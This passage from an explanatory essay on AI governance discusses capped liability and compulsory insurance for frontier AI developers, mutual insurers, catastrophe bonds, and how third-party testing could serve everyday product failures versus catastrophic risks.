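Trout would apply parts of this system to the developers of the most advanced AI models. They would be liable for harm from events that caused, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe, even if they hadn't been careless. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure it. A company can't pay more than it has, so if the cap is well above a developer's assets and insurance covers the difference, victims can recover more than they could from an uninsured developer with unlimited liability.

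In the later article on regulation by insurance, Trout favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. The law would stop a developer from meeting the requirement with a captive insurer of its own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026), adds that a mutual could enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. All three work for AIUC.

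A mutual insurer whose cover was compulsory could require inspections that METR can only request. Its members would also have a reason to look for one another's faults, because they would share the losses. If one of five equal members caused a $10 billion loss and the mutual had no reinsurance, each of the five would pay $2 billion.

The nuclear precedent is a weaker guide to how members would cooperate. American electricity companies mostly served separate areas when they set up their institute, so they had little to lose by sharing safety lessons. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A mutual with only a few members might also hesitate to punish one that paid a large part of its premiums. Independent inspectors and a regulator that could act on their findings would help with both problems.

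Finding enough money would also be hard. Trout thinks raising the cap far above about $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful. But Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope only with catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars. If the cap were near $200 billion, developers and the government would have to cover most of it.

Other proposals would spread the cost differently. An article in Lawfare proposes making leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't pay for, so that they would monitor each other. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but can lose them their whole investment if a specified disaster happens. Both would still need a trusted tester, because companies don't usually let rivals inspect their models, and investors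 can't sensibly price a risk that nobody has examined.

METR and government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test models for dangerous capabilities. AVERI, a non-profit, works on how outsiders should audit AI developers. These organisations don't need insurance claims to justify their work, so they can study disasters that nobody insures. Their weakness is access to unreleased models, because a developer that grants access voluntarily can set conditions on it or withdraw it.

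Governments can run classified tests that private evaluators can't, for example on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers summary scores from such tests. This would help insurers set prices, though buyers and other researchers might not be able to check the results.

### Everyday failures and catastrophes

Crash testing is a better model for everyday failures of AI products, such as bad medical advice, invented refund policies or harmful conversations with teenagers. These failures happen often enough to study, and testers can reproduce many of them without endangering anyone. Testers can also publish most of the results, so a parent or company that sees a bad grade can choose another product.

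Trout expects market pressure to leave insurers less to add here, but buyers can respond only to faults they know about, so a trusted comparison could still help. Insurers wouldn't have to fund it, though their money would mainly make the testing body less dependent on the companies it grades.

Crash testing is a poor model for testing AI for catastrophic risks. There are few or no past catastrophes to compare with test results, and testers may have to keep the most important results secret. Buyers also can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product. If a terrorist used one company's AI model to make a biological weapon, the victims would include people who used a different model or none at all. Tests can still reveal that a model has a dangerous ability or that its safeguards are easy to defeat. But a model that passes may have weaknesses that nobody thought to look for, so inspections,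 compulsory insurance and regulation are more suitable than a public grade.

Insurers have the strongest reason to fund research on failures that cost each customer a modest amount but add up to a very large loss. If a fault in one model cost 10,000 insured companies $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion. No single company would lose enough to justify funding the research needed to prevent it, and a developer whose contracts capped its liability might pay only a fraction of the total. The insurers would pay most of it, unless their policies excluded the loss.

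A testing body could study such failures safely by building a copy of a company's systems, cutting off the AI model and measuring how much work stopped. It could then repeat the test with another provider's model as a backup. If the backup prevented most of the losses, insurers could charge less to companies that kept one ready.
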